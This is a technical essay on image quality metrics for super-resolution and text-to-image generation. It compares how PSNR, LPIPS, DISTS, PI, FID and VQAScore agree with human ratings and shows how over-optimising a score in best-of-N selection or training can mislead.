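Ranking GANs against each other is harder, and PI ranks these four badly, with an SRCC of −0.4. It places RankSRGAN first and ESRGAN last, while the raters placed ESRGAN first. Four models are only enough for an illustration, however, and the negative correlation disappears in the extended paper's longer table. Across that table's 13 full GAN models, several of which are versions of the same method, PI and LPIPS each have an SRCC of +0.58 with human ratings. ESRGAN accounts for most of PI's errors, and without it PI's SRCC rises to 0.86.

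Which correlation matters depends on how the metric is used. A leaderboard compares average scores, so PI may be adequate there. A program that picks the best of several restorations of the same photograph needs a metric that can rank them. Neither correlation measures this ability directly, because one pools scores from different photographs and the other averages scores across photographs.

### Twelve methods and six years of progress

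The same table shows that a higher PSNR did not reliably mean a higher human rating. From 2013 to 2016, PSNR rose from 23.35 to 24.13 dB, while human ratings stayed between 1,355 and 1,387 with no upward trend. EDSR then raised PSNR by another decibel and the rating by 83 points, enough that it would win about 62% of comparisons with VDSR. SRGAN's PSNR was 2.6 dB lower than EDSR's, but its rating was 47 points higher.

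Gu and colleagues give two examples to support their warning against optimising too hard for one metric, but their data contradict the first. They write that RCAN, which its developers designed to beat EDSR on PSNR, has an even lower human rating than EDSR. In their table, RCAN's rating is 8 points higher, a gap that means people would prefer it 51% of the time, so the two methods are in effect tied. The extended paper repeats both the sentence and the figures.

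Gu and colleagues' other example is PI, which they say ESRGAN and then RankSRGAN kept improving, although human ratings stopped rising after ESRGAN. The table shows that RankSRGAN did improve PI, as its developers intended. But ESRGAN's PI of 3.22 is worse than the 2.77 of SRGAN, which came out a year earlier, so ESRGAN did not become the raters' favourite by improving PI.

### How RankSRGAN optimised for PI

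RankSRGAN starts from SRGAN and adds a second network, called the Ranker, which learns to imitate a metric. The developers first restore a set of images with several existing methods and compute the metric, such as NIQE or Ma, for each result. They then train the Ranker on pairs of results. If the metric rates image $i$ better than image $j$, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the Ranker's scores with lower meaning better, a standard form of the loss is

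$$\max(0,\; s_i - s_j + \varepsilon)$$

This loss is zero once the better image is ahead by the margin $\varepsilon$, and it grows as the Ranker gets the order more wrong. Finally, they train the super-resolution network on SRGAN's usual losses plus the Ranker's score of the network's output. The Ranker is a neural network, so it supplies the gradients that training needs.

The Ranker learns how a metric orders images, not the metric's value. *RankSRGAN* (2021), an extended account of the method, compares this Ranker with one trained to predict the value by minimising squared error. SRGAN and ESRGAN images have similar NIQE values, and the value-predicting Ranker tended to learn the overall distribution of those values, which helps little in telling the two methods apart.

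The result has a better PI than ESRGAN (2.56 against 3.22) but is rated 16 points lower. That rating gap is tiny, corresponding to a 52% preference for ESRGAN, so this is arguably weak evidence of the score improving while quality falls.

The raters could barely separate the two versions, so this comparison is weak evidence of harm. But two other versions of RankSRGAN in the longer table follow the same pattern, with a better PI than ESRGAN and ratings 24 and 31 points lower. The difference is therefore probably real, but small.

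RankSRGAN is SRGAN with the Ranker added, so comparing these two is the closest we have to a before-and-after test of over-optimisation. ESRGAN is a different system, which makes it less suitable for this comparison. PI improved from 2.77 for SRGAN to 2.56 for RankSRGAN, and the human rating rose by 24 points. Optimising for the metric seems to have helped slightly, or at least done no harm.

Two more methods in the longer table, BOE and EPSR, come in three versions each, which their developers released with different strengths of GAN effect. In both, PI and the human rating improved together at every step. BOE's PI fell from 4.50 to 2.64 as its rating rose from 1,420 to 1,482, and EPSR's PI fell from 3.66 to 2.72 as its rating rose from 1,447 to 1,494. PSNR fell by about 2 dB. LPIPS got worse for EPSR, from 0.251 to 0.292, even though raters found the images closer to the originals. These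 versions are the closest PIPAL comes to rating one system in stages, but with only three of each, ratings might still fall if PI improved further.

The result also depends on what raters are asked. *RankSRGAN* (2019), the paper that introduced the model, reports a study in which 30 people ranked images by how natural and realistic they looked, and RankSRGAN came out ahead of ESRGAN. The PIPAL raters, who judged likeness to the original image, put ESRGAN ahead. Both results can be right. PI is calculated without the original, so optimising for it could well make images look more natural without making them more faithful. However, RankSRGAN's developers ran the study that favoured it.

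An experiment by Gu and colleagues provides better evidence for the warning. They used gradients to alter an ESRGAN output so that it scored better on one metric at a time, and this produced serious artefacts even when the metric was LPIPS or DISTS.

### Why misplaced texture costs so much

GANs often restore the right kind of texture slightly out of place. Full-reference metrics that compare images position by position penalise this heavily. For example, suppose the original image has stripes one pixel wide that alternate between 78 and 178. A restoration that reproduces the stripes perfectly but shifts them one pixel to the side is off by 100 everywhere, for an MSE of 10,000. A flat grey image at 128 has no stripes but is off by only 50 everywhere, for an MSE of 2,500 and a PSNR about 6 dB higher.

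People are much more forgiving of small shifts in position. Gu and colleagues cite research on visual masking, in which one part of an image makes another harder to perceive. At a strong edge, viewers notice the contour and shape more than the exact position, and in dense texture they don't notice small shifts at all.

To check whether this explains the metrics' trouble with GANs, the researchers plotted human ratings against FSIMc, a classical metric that compares local features such as edges. Images with added noise and images with compression damage fell along one curve, so the metric handles both consistently. GAN outputs fell off that curve, with better human ratings than FSIMc predicted. They overlapped with images the researchers had deliberately warped by shifting small regions a few pixels. The SRCC was low for both, at 0.31 for warped images and 0.41 for GAN outputs. These results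 are suggestive, but FSIMc may misjudge the two kinds of image for different reasons.

A more direct test is to make a metric tolerate small shifts and see whether it improves. LPIPS is sensitive to shifts because the recognition network inside it shrinks its feature maps by max pooling, which splits each map into small blocks and keeps the largest value in each. If a row of features repeats 0, 0, 1, 1, keeping the larger value of each pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one pixel, so that it repeats 0, 1, 1, 0, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, and the pattern is lost.

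Anti-aliased pooling blurs the map slightly before shrinking it. The version called $\ell_2$ pooling squares the features $x$, averages neighbours with a small blurring kernel $g$, and takes the square root:

$$P(x)=\sqrt{g * (x\odot x)}$$

With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ on three neighbouring positions, both rows above give 0.50, 0.87, 0.50, 0.87, so the shift does not change the result.

Replacing max pooling with $\ell_2$ pooling raised the SRCC of LPIPS on GAN outputs from 0.486 to 0.494. The conference paper reports a larger gain, to 0.514, for another anti-aliased design called BlurPool. But in the extended paper, Gu and colleagues give the same figures for a different component, a layer that searches for matching features nearby, so one of the two labels must be wrong. The smaller gain from $\ell_2$ pooling is the only one that both papers attribute to anti-aliased pooling.

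The search layer compares each feature in the restored image with the closest match within $d$ places of the same position in the original, and its results are more convincing. As $d$ grows from 1 to 3, the SRCC on GAN outputs rises from 0.514 to 0.550. It falls at larger $d$, presumably because a wide enough search finds a match for anything. Intolerance of small shifts therefore explains only part of the problem, since 0.55 is still far below the SRCC that metrics reach on error-minimising networks, and DISTS reaches the same level without any search.

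Training on new human judgements helped more than changing the architecture. On a held-out part of PIPAL, LPIPS had an SRCC of 0.533. The researchers' own network, with $\ell_2$ pooling and the search layer, reached 0.632 after training on the same older judgements as LPIPS. After retraining on PIPAL, LPIPS reached 0.684 and the new network reached 0.703. A metric refitted to the GANs of 2020 may need refitting again when generators change.

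### Diffusion models and the SRIQA ratings

*Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SRIQA-Bench, a benchmark with ratings of restored images. It takes 100 photographs, degrades them and restores each with ten methods. Two of the methods, SwinIR and RRDB, are regression networks. The other eight are generative and include GANs such as Real-ESRGAN and diffusion models such as SUPIR and StableSR.

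Forty people compared every pair of versions of each photograph with the original on screen, and at least ten people judged each pair. They were told to choose the image that was clearly more faithful to the original or, if the two were comparably faithful, the one with better quality. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each metric's ranking matched their choice; guessing would give 50%.

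| Metric | Regression | Generative | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 80.7 | 41.7 | 34.7 |
| SSIM | 83.0 | 45.3 | 37.4 |
| LPIPS | 82.0 | 63.9 | 65.8 |
| DISTS | 83.3 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| A-FINE | 83.3 | 78.9 | 82.4 |

PSNR would have done better by tossing a coin, and better still by reversing its answers.

The regression column overstates how well the metrics rank restorations. The benchmark has 55 pairs per photograph, which is the number of pairs among eleven images, so it seems to include the original alongside the ten restorations. If so, two of the three pairs in that column compare the original with a soft restoration. A full-reference metric always gives the original a perfect score, and raters will almost always have chosen it too. Chen and colleagues similarly attribute the high figures to regression outputs being clearly worse than their references. The 80.7% for PSNR is therefore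 weak evidence that it can rank SwinIR and RRDB.

On the same reading, 36 of the 55 pairs belong to the generative column and 16 are mixed, comparing a regression output with a generative one. The three PSNR figures then imply that PSNR agreed with raters on only about 10% of the mixed pairs. Since PSNR nearly always scores the regression output higher, raters must have picked the generative output about 90% of the time, even though they had been told to put fidelity first. The implied agreement for LPIPS on the mixed pairs is 67%.

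Retraining on newer data again helps, but unevenly. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LPIPS on a collection that included PIPAL and their own ratings of diffusion outputs. Its agreement with raters rose from 65.8% to 72.2% over all pairs but stayed at 64% on generative pairs. The gain came from ranking regression outputs correctly, not from distinguishing between generative outputs. Ratings of GAN images do not reliably carry over. CKDN, a metric trained on PIPAL, agreed with raters on 47.4% of all SRIQA pairs, slightly worse than guessing.

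### GAN outputs against diffusion outputs

Hu and colleagues computed several metrics on the SRIQA images and grouped the methods by type. PSNR and SSIM are highest for regression networks, lower for GANs and lowest for diffusion models. LPIPS ranks GANs above regression networks, as people do, but ranks diffusion models below GANs. Hu and colleagues consider this last ranking a mistake. In their examples of buildings, faces and animal fur, the diffusion outputs have clearer contours, more plausible anatomy and more realistic hair. They argue that LPIPS responds to fine detail whether or not the detail makes sense.

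They may well be right that the diffusion outputs are better, but they base this claim on their own inspection of examples. Chen and colleagues also say that diffusion methods generally produce more plausible textures than GANs, and they too pool the two in their results. The SRIQA raters compared GAN and diffusion outputs directly, and their choices would settle the question, but neither paper reports those choices separately.

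Another possible explanation for LPIPS's rankings is that it measures distance from the original, and a diffusion model that invents richer detail may move further from the original while looking better. LPIPS could then measure likeness accurately and still be a poor guide to quality. The generative pairs suggest that this explanation is incomplete, since LPIPS matched only 64% of choices by raters who were told to put likeness first.

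People do not prefer diffusion outputs for every kind of picture. In a user study by Hu and colleagues, SUPIR, a diffusion model, did at least as well as HAT, a super-resolution transformer, in 83.5% of comparisons overall. But HAT did at least as well as SUPIR in 77.7% of comparisons for hand-drawn images and 66.6% for cartoons and comics. Hu and colleagues suggest that diffusion models distort stylised content. An average score on a test set of photographs would not show this difference.

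### When the restored image beats the original

Diffusion models can also produce images that look better than the original, yet every metric that compares the two is built on the assumption that the original is the best possible version. Chen and colleagues tested this assumption with a second dataset, DiffIQA. They ran 29,868 image crops through a diffusion-based enhancer six times each, with different settings, sometimes degrading the input first. Three people compared each result with its original. By majority vote, 42.5% of the results looked better than the original, 13.8% looked similar and 42.7% looked worse.

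Standard full-reference metrics cannot register a test image as better than the original, because they penalise any difference between the two. LPIPS agreed with raters 94.7% of the time when the original was better and 23.7% of the time when the test image was better. For DISTS, which did comparatively well on GANs, the figures were 94.8% and 21.4%. Its tolerance of misplaced texture does not help when the original is noisy or soft.

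A-FINE, the metric that Chen and colleagues propose, adds a judgement of how natural the image looks. For an original $x$ and a test image $y$, with lower scores better, it computes

$$D(x,y)=F(x,y)+e^{k(N(x)-N(y))}\,N(y)$$

Here $F$ measures fidelity much as DISTS does, $N$ measures the naturalness of each image on its own, and $k$ is a constant learned in training. When the original looks much more natural than the test image, $N(x)$ is far below $N(y)$, so the exponential is close to zero and the metric reduces to fidelity. When the test image looks more natural, the weight on naturalness grows.

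A-FINE agreed with raters on 78.9% of generative pairs in SRIQA, against 66.6% for DISTS. The same team designed the metric and collected the test ratings, so an independent check would be useful. Training on the new ratings explains only part of the improvement over DISTS. A version trained only on the older datasets still reached 71.8%, so the rest comes from A-FINE's design and larger network. Chen and colleagues report a remaining trade-off, because the settings that work best on enhanced images differ from those that work best on damaged ones.

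## Choosing the best of many outputs by a score

A metric that makes many mistakes can still help pick a good image from several. In best-of-N selection, a program scores N images for the same prompt, or N restorations of the same photograph, and keeps the one with the highest score. For small N, the benefit depends on how well the score ranks typical outputs. As N grows, it depends increasingly on the few outputs with the highest scores.

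### The expected gain

Take all the images a generator could make for one prompt, and measure their score $S$ and human-rated quality $Q$ in standard deviations from the average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

$$Q = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score favours no particular value of the noise, so the noise averages zero in the chosen image too. The expected gain is therefore

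$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{best}}] = \rho\, m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal values. It is 1.03 for N = 4, 1.49 for N = 9 and 2.51 for N = 100, so each further image adds less.

PSNR had a correlation of 0.28 with human ratings of GAN restorations. With that correlation, choosing the highest-scoring of N = 9 outputs raises expected quality by 0.28 × 1.49, or about 0.42 standard deviations. The chosen image's score is on average 1.49 standard deviations above the mean, so it overstates the improvement more than threefold. In this model, selection cannot lower expected quality for any N as long as the correlation is positive.

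The relevant correlation is among images made for the same prompt, but the PSNR figure pools different photographs, so the example only roughly indicates the size of the effect.

### How a rare artefact reverses the gain

Now suppose that 1 output in 100 has an artefact that always wins on the score, and that these outputs have a quality of −3. The other 99 follow the normal model with a correlation of 0.5. The program picks an artefact whenever at least one of the N images has it, which happens with probability $1-0.99^N$. The expected quality is

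$$0.99^N \times 0.5\,m_N \;-\; 3\,(1-0.99^N)$$

| N | Chance of picking an artefact | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.38 |
| 7 | 7% | 0.43 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.41 |
| 30 | 26% | −0.03 |
| 100 | 63% | −1.44 |

Early on, each extra image raises the chance of picking an artefact by about one percentage point, which lowers expected quality by roughly 0.03. The benefit of a wider choice is much larger at first but shrinks quickly. The second image adds about 0.28 and the eighth only about 0.04, which no longer offsets the loss from artefacts. At N = 30 the whole gain is gone, and beyond that a random pick would be better.

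An ordinary test of the metric would barely reveal the problem. The SRCC between score and quality would be about 0.44 on a random sample of outputs, compared with 0.48 without artefacts. The SRCC weights every output equally, whereas the output selected by best-of-100 is in the top 1% of scores 63% of the time.

One remedy is to keep N small, and another is to remove artefacts before ranking. A separate check that caught nine in ten of them would raise the expected quality at N = 100 from −1.44 to about 0.85. But the check has to detect the artefacts that inflate the score, and a second network of the same kind may well miss them too.

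### Ranking images from DALL-E 3 and SD-XL

Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*, tested best-of-N selection against human ratings. For each of 800 prompts from GenAI-Bench, their collection of prompts written by professional designers, they generated nine images with DALL-E 3 and nine with SD-XL. Three annotators rated all 14,400 images from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the prompt.

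The researchers preferred VQAScore, which is the probability that a network that answers questions about pictures gives to "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt. The table shows how much picking the highest-scoring image, rather than a random one, changed the average human rating. Random picks averaged 4.11 for DALL-E 3 and 3.48 for SD-XL.

| Ranked by | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SD-XL, best of 3 | SD-XL, best of 9 |
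|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| HPSv2 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| ImageReward | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| PickScore | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| VQAScore | +0.12 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.27 |
| The human ratings themselves | +0.35 | +0.57 | +0.36 | +0.64 |

Li and colleagues summarise this as a gain of 0.2 to 0.3 from ranking three to nine images by VQAScore. The table shows a gain of that size with nine images, but only about half as large with three. They also write that ranking by CLIPScore often leaves ratings the same or lower. SD-XL improved slightly, however, and DALL-E 3's drop of 0.02 over 800 prompts could easily be chance.

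Under the normal model, the gain from nine images should be 1.76 times the gain from three. For VQAScore, the ratio is close to this, at 1.8 and 1.9 for the two generators. For PickScore it is only 1.2 and 1.3, and for HPSv2 and ImageReward on DALL-E 3, the gain is no larger with nine images than with three. This could happen if a score's highest values were less trustworthy than the rest, as in the artefact example. However, the differences on DALL-E 3 are only a few hundredths of a point, so this is weak evidence at most.

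In the normal model, the gain from a score divided by the gain from a perfect ranking equals the correlation $\rho$. For nine images, this ratio is about 0.4 for VQAScore on both generators, and for PickScore it is 0.11 on DALL-E 3 and 0.25 on SD-XL. These are slight underestimates, because the human ranking is graded on the same ratings it was based on. When Li and colleagues correlated the scores with ratings across many prompts and six image generators, the correlation was 0.46 for VQAScore and 0.37 for PickScore. A good part of PickScore's correlation therefore seems to come from differences between prompts and between generators, which don't help in choosing between nine images for one prompt.

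The annotators judged only whether the image matched the prompt, not how much they liked it, so PickScore's small gains here do not contradict the earlier test in which raters preferred the images it selected.

Li and colleagues also looked at images on which VQAScore and people disagreed. The errors in the score came from counting large numbers of objects, detecting small details and interpreting ambiguous prompts. With a larger N, such an error would be more likely to determine which image is chosen.

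### When people check the picks

More recently, Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate up to 32 images for each of 398 prompts that specify objects, counts, colours or positions. He mainly chose among them with a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input, used in the same way as VQAScore. The chosen image counted as correct only if two other networks, another VLM and an object detector, both passed it.

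| How the image was chosen | Correct images |
|---|---|
| One image, no choice | 41.2% |
| Best of 16 by PickScore | 46.5% |
| Best of 16 by CLIPScore | 47.2% |
| Best of 16 by the VLM | 58.8% |
| Best of 16 by a perfect picker | 75.6% |

Choosing by the VLM's score gave about half of the possible gain, and choosing by PickScore or CLIPScore gave about a sixth. The ordering is roughly the same as in GenAI-Bench. Doubling the number of candidate images to 32 raised the VLM's figure only to 60.3%.

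*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* suggests why preference scores do so poorly at this. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each score an image with a correct and an incorrect description and checked which description scored higher. On a test of where objects are, PickScore was right 50.6% of the time and ImageReward 52.0%, which is no better than guessing. HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, was right 85.9% of the time, but the VLM it was built from was right 97.0% of the time. Training on human preferences made it better at predicting what people like but worse at checking what is in the picture. The researchers attribute this to the preference pairs, in which the two images usually differ in style as well as accuracy, so a network can learn to judge by style.

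Three people who did not know the study's hypotheses labelled images for all of Bhatnagar's prompts. They found 70.4% of the VLM's best-of-16 picks correct. The VLM judge marked 77.1% of the same picks correct, and the detector marked 59.5% correct.

The VLM judge passed 34.7% of the best-of-N picks that people had marked wrong, but only 18.8% of the wrong images from a second version of the generator, which nobody had selected by score. Bhatnagar's explanation is that a VLM had already ranked each pick above 15 other images, so the wrong picks tend to have errors that VLMs miss. The two groups of images came from different models, which may account for some of the gap. But two other VLM judges, one from another family, passed the wrong picks in the same way.

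A held-out metric is a weak safeguard if it resembles the metric used for selection. The detector, which works quite differently, passed only 13.6% of the wrong picks, but it also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones.

Selection also has limits when the picker is excellent. When a person looked through up to eight images per prompt, they found a correct one for 79.1% of all prompts, but for only 51.9% of those that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another.

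Human ratings did not clearly fall as N grew in either experiment. But Li and colleagues stopped at nine images, and people labelled Bhatnagar's VLM picks only at N = 16, so neither experiment covered the large values of N at which a rare artefact would do the most damage.

### Searching along the way

Best-of-N generates every candidate image in full before scoring it. Several newer methods score candidates while the diffusion model is still removing noise, drop the low-scoring ones and generate new candidates from the high-scoring ones. Others start again from random noise close to the noise that produced the highest-scoring image so far.

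These methods optimise the score more strongly, at least in principle. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) proposes one such method and acknowledges that its outputs could act as adversarial examples, which are images that exploit weaknesses in the scoring network. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) calls this verifier hacking and warns that optimising one metric can make another worse.

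In practice, the searches have often done worse than plain best-of-N. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same running time, up to 300 seconds per prompt. With the smallest of their three generators, best-of-N had an average benchmark score of 0.65 on GenAI-Bench prompts, while three search methods scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The searches spend time scoring unfinished images, whereas best-of-N uses that time to make more candidates. Bhatnagar tried two searches with the same amount of computation as best-of-16, and each gained only 1.8 percentage points as scored by his automatic judges.

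Rawal and colleagues also varied the score used to choose outputs and the score used to measure the result. The gains were largest when the two were the same, at 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. Choosing with general-purpose VLMs gave smaller gains of 6 to 14%, but on all three measures.

They suspect that ImageReward is especially prone to over-optimisation, partly because its scores jump with a small pool of candidates and then stay flat as the pool grows. The 270% gain is poor evidence for this, because a preference score has no natural zero and a percentage gain can be arbitrarily large if the starting value is close to zero. Without human ratings, a flat curve does not show over-optimisation either. The comparison does show that a gain on the score used for selection is weak evidence of gains on other measures.

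Rawal and colleagues also found that when a VLM graded candidates from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for the highest grade, and in about 30% of prompts at least 20 candidates shared it. This made the final choice close to random. They therefore use the grades to discard the weaker half and to set a starting Elo rating for each remaining image. The VLM then compares those images in pairs, and each result updates the ratings.

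### Choosing between whole models

Developers also use scores to choose between generators, or between saved versions of one generator. The usual metric for this is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images, typically 50,000, with a set of real ones. A recognition network called Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers. FID summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these numbers and computes

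$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions, and lower is better.

With a single feature, the FID formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator with the right mean but half the standard deviation produces too little variety and gets an FID of 0.25. A generator with the right standard deviation but a mean that is off by 0.5 produces images that are systematically off and gets the same FID.

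Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID and 16 other metrics with human judgement. They generated images with 41 models trained on four datasets: small pictures of objects (CIFAR10), larger pictures of objects (ImageNet), bedrooms and faces. More than 1,000 paid participants saw real and generated images one at a time and judged whether each was real, giving 207,000 responses in total. The researchers rated each model by how often participants answered incorrectly.

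In one study, no common metric based on Inception correlated strongly with human error rates outside CIFAR10. People found diffusion models' images the most realistic on three of the four datasets, and about as realistic as GANs' on faces. FID often ranked the GANs higher.

Part of the reason is that Inception learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Stein and colleagues traced which parts of an image affected FID and found that the important parts were typically outside the face in pictures of faces, and often a single object in pictures of bedrooms.

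A lack of variety does not explain the diffusion models' worse FID scores. FID also rewards variety, which people judging one image at a time cannot see, so Stein and colleagues measured variety within each ImageNet category. Most diffusion models were closer to the real images in variety than GigaGAN, a GAN with a better FID.

Their remedy keeps the formula but replaces Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without category labels on a large and varied collection of images. The resulting distance correlated well with human error rates and still takes variety into account. When they increased the guidance on one diffusion model, its images fooled people more often but became more alike, and the DINOv2 distance got worse.

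Two features of the study make the case against FID less clear-cut. The researchers ran each model with the settings that gave its lowest FID and chose some models for being among the best on FID. Selecting on a metric can narrow its range, which tends to weaken its correlation with anything else. The researchers also compared several replacement networks on the same human data before recommending DINOv2, so its advantage may shrink on new models.

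FID can also be used to select outputs. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) searched for starting noise that would improve FID on ImageNet, and FID improved substantially as the search grew. They rightly present this only as a proof of concept, since a search is bound to improve the score it selects on.

For text-to-image models, a distance between sets of images has the further drawback that it ignores whether each image matches its prompt. More recent comparisons therefore often use prompt tests such as GenEval, in which an object detector checks for the right objects, counts, colours and positions. These tests can favour one model over another too. Bhatnagar compared the VLM's best-of-16 picks with single images from a version of the same generator that other researchers had fine-tuned with GenEval's detector as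 the reward:

| Judged by | Best of 16 | One image, fine-tuned model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| VLM | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

People preferred the fine-tuned model by a modest margin (95% interval 0.8 to 10.3 points). The margin was twice as large under the detector, which resembles the reward used in fine-tuning. The detector recognised 89.7% of the fine-tuned model's correct images but only 78.9% of the picker's correct images. Under the VLM judge, which resembles the picker, there was no margin. After correction for the number of tests in the study, only the difference between the VLM judge and people remained statistically significant. But GenEval's own code showed the same bias as the detector on the prompts it could score, passing 81 to 86% of the fine-tuned model's correct images and 56 to 70%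 of the picker's.

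## Training a network against a full-reference metric

Training a network on a metric optimises the metric harder than best-of-N selection does, because training changes the images the network makes. Ding and colleagues trained networks on eleven full-reference metrics and had people compare the outputs. Before training, they used a much simpler test to check whether each metric was fit to optimise.

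### Recovering a photograph from its score

The test uses one photograph $x$ and a starting image $y$, which is either random noise or a heavily compressed copy of $x$. Gradient descent adjusts the pixels of $y$ to minimise $D(x,y)$, where $D$ is a full-reference metric for which lower scores are better. Since $x$ itself gets a perfect score, minimising a metric that suits optimisation should recover $x$. MSE passes trivially, because gradient descent on it moves every pixel straight towards its value in $x$.

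Ding and colleagues ran the test with 17 metrics. In every case, the final image scored much better than the starting image. The metrics that recovered the photograph included DISTS, MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that compares the images at several sizes) and NLPD, which models the early stages of human vision before measuring the error.

Many of the others did not. Optimising for LPIPS from noise restored most of the structure but left visible artefacts, while optimising for GMSD, a classical metric that compares edges, failed badly. Optimising for PieAPP or DeepIQA, another learned metric, from the compressed copy improved the score but made the image look worse.

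### What a metric discards

Most metrics convert each image into a set of measurements and compare those. If the conversion is injective, two different images never have the same measurements, so only an exact copy of the original can match it perfectly. Ding and colleagues call conversions that are not injective "surjective", but a surjective mapping can also be injective, so "many-to-one" is more accurate.

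GMSD measures how steeply brightness changes at each pixel and ignores the brightness itself. A row of pixels with values 78, 178, 78, 178 has the same steps as a row with values 28, 128, 28, 128, so an image that is 50 levels too dark can match the original perfectly. This hardly matters on a fixed collection of test images if few of them have the wrong brightness. But when a network is trained against GMSD alone, the brightness of its output can drift because the metric doesn't penalise the change.

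Metric designers often discard image information on purpose. GTI-CNN, another of the 17, is a learned metric designed to ignore small shifts and rotations, as people do. Its network shrinks the image in four stages and loses a good deal of structure. Ignoring harmless shifts improves agreement with raters, but because of the lost information, many damaged images also get nearly the same measurements as the reference image.

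GMSD has a second flaw, in how it turns a map of local similarities into one number. The similarity at each pixel is between 0 and 1, and the score is the standard deviation of the map, with 0 as perfect. The score therefore doesn't penalise damage that lowers similarity equally everywhere, however severe it is. If half the pixels have a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.9, the score is 0.05, but if every pixel has a similarity of 0.5, the score is a perfect 0.

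A metric can also fail the recovery test without being many-to-one, because gradient descent may stop at a local minimum, where no small change improves the image even though a better one exists. The result can therefore depend on the starting image. Optimising the many-to-one metrics generally recovered more structure when starting from the compressed copy than from noise, since the copy already had roughly the right brightness everywhere.

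### How DISTS combines texture and structure

DISTS passes the recovery test even though it tolerates a change of texture. It runs both images through the recognition network VGG and compares each feature map as a whole. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021), which presents a later variant of DISTS, lists this whole-map comparison as one of three changes from SSIM and LPIPS. The other two are $\ell_2$ pooling in place of max pooling and the use of the image itself as an extra feature map.

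For map $j$ of layer $i$, let $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ be the averages over the map for the two images, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ the variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. The texture similarity $l$ compares the averages, and the structure similarity $s$ compares the layout:

$$l_{ij}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

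$$\mathrm{DISTS}(x,y)=1-\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\big(\alpha_{ij}\,l_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,s_{ij}\big)$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and $\beta_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants, as in SSIM. Ding and colleagues fitted the weights both to match human ratings and to give a small distance between patches cut from the same texture.

Rearranging the two similarities shows why only the original gets a perfect score:

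$$1-l_{ij}=\frac{(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1},\qquad 1-s_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x-y)}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

For each feature map, DISTS has one term that compares the means of the two images and one that compares their structure. Neither term can be negative, so DISTS is zero only if all the terms are zero. One extra map is the image itself. Its structure term is zero only if the two images differ by a constant, and its mean term then forces that constant to be zero, so the images must be identical. This argument fails without the extra map, because VGG discards information at every layer.

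The tolerance comes from the texture terms. In the earlier example, the original has stripes that alternate between 78 and 178, and the copy is shifted by one pixel. On the raw pixels, DISTS still rates a flat grey image as a better match than the shifted stripes. Both have the same average as the original, but the structure term $s$ is about −1 for the shifted stripes and about 0 for the grey image. Deeper in the network, though, a feature that responds to stripes has the same average for the original and the shifted copy, so the texture term $l$ is 1. For the grey image, that average and $l$ are both near zero. With enough weight on the texture terms, DISTS rates the shifted stripes as the better match.

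Ding and colleagues tested whether averages can describe a texture by adjusting a random image until its 1,475 averages, one for each of 1,472 feature maps and three colour channels, matched those of a photographed texture. The result looked similar to the target for a wide variety of textures. They also compared a photograph of grass with a compressed copy of it and with a clean photograph of another part of the same grass. PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and five other metrics scored the compressed copy as closer to the original, contrary to human ratings, while DISTS scored the clean photograph as closer.

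### Forty-four networks

For the main experiment, Ding and colleagues dropped metrics that had done badly in the recovery test and metrics that resembled one another. The screening was not strict, since GMSD stayed in. The eleven that remained were mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of the pixel errors without squaring), MS-SSIM, NLPD, GMSD, LPIPS, DISTS and five more classical metrics:

- VIF estimates how much of the information in the original survives in the test image.
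- CW-SSIM is a version of SSIM designed to tolerate small shifts and rotations.
- MAD, "most apparent distortion", treats faint and obvious damage by different rules.
- FSIM compares edges and other simple features.
- VSI does much the same but gives more weight to the parts of the image that attract the eye.

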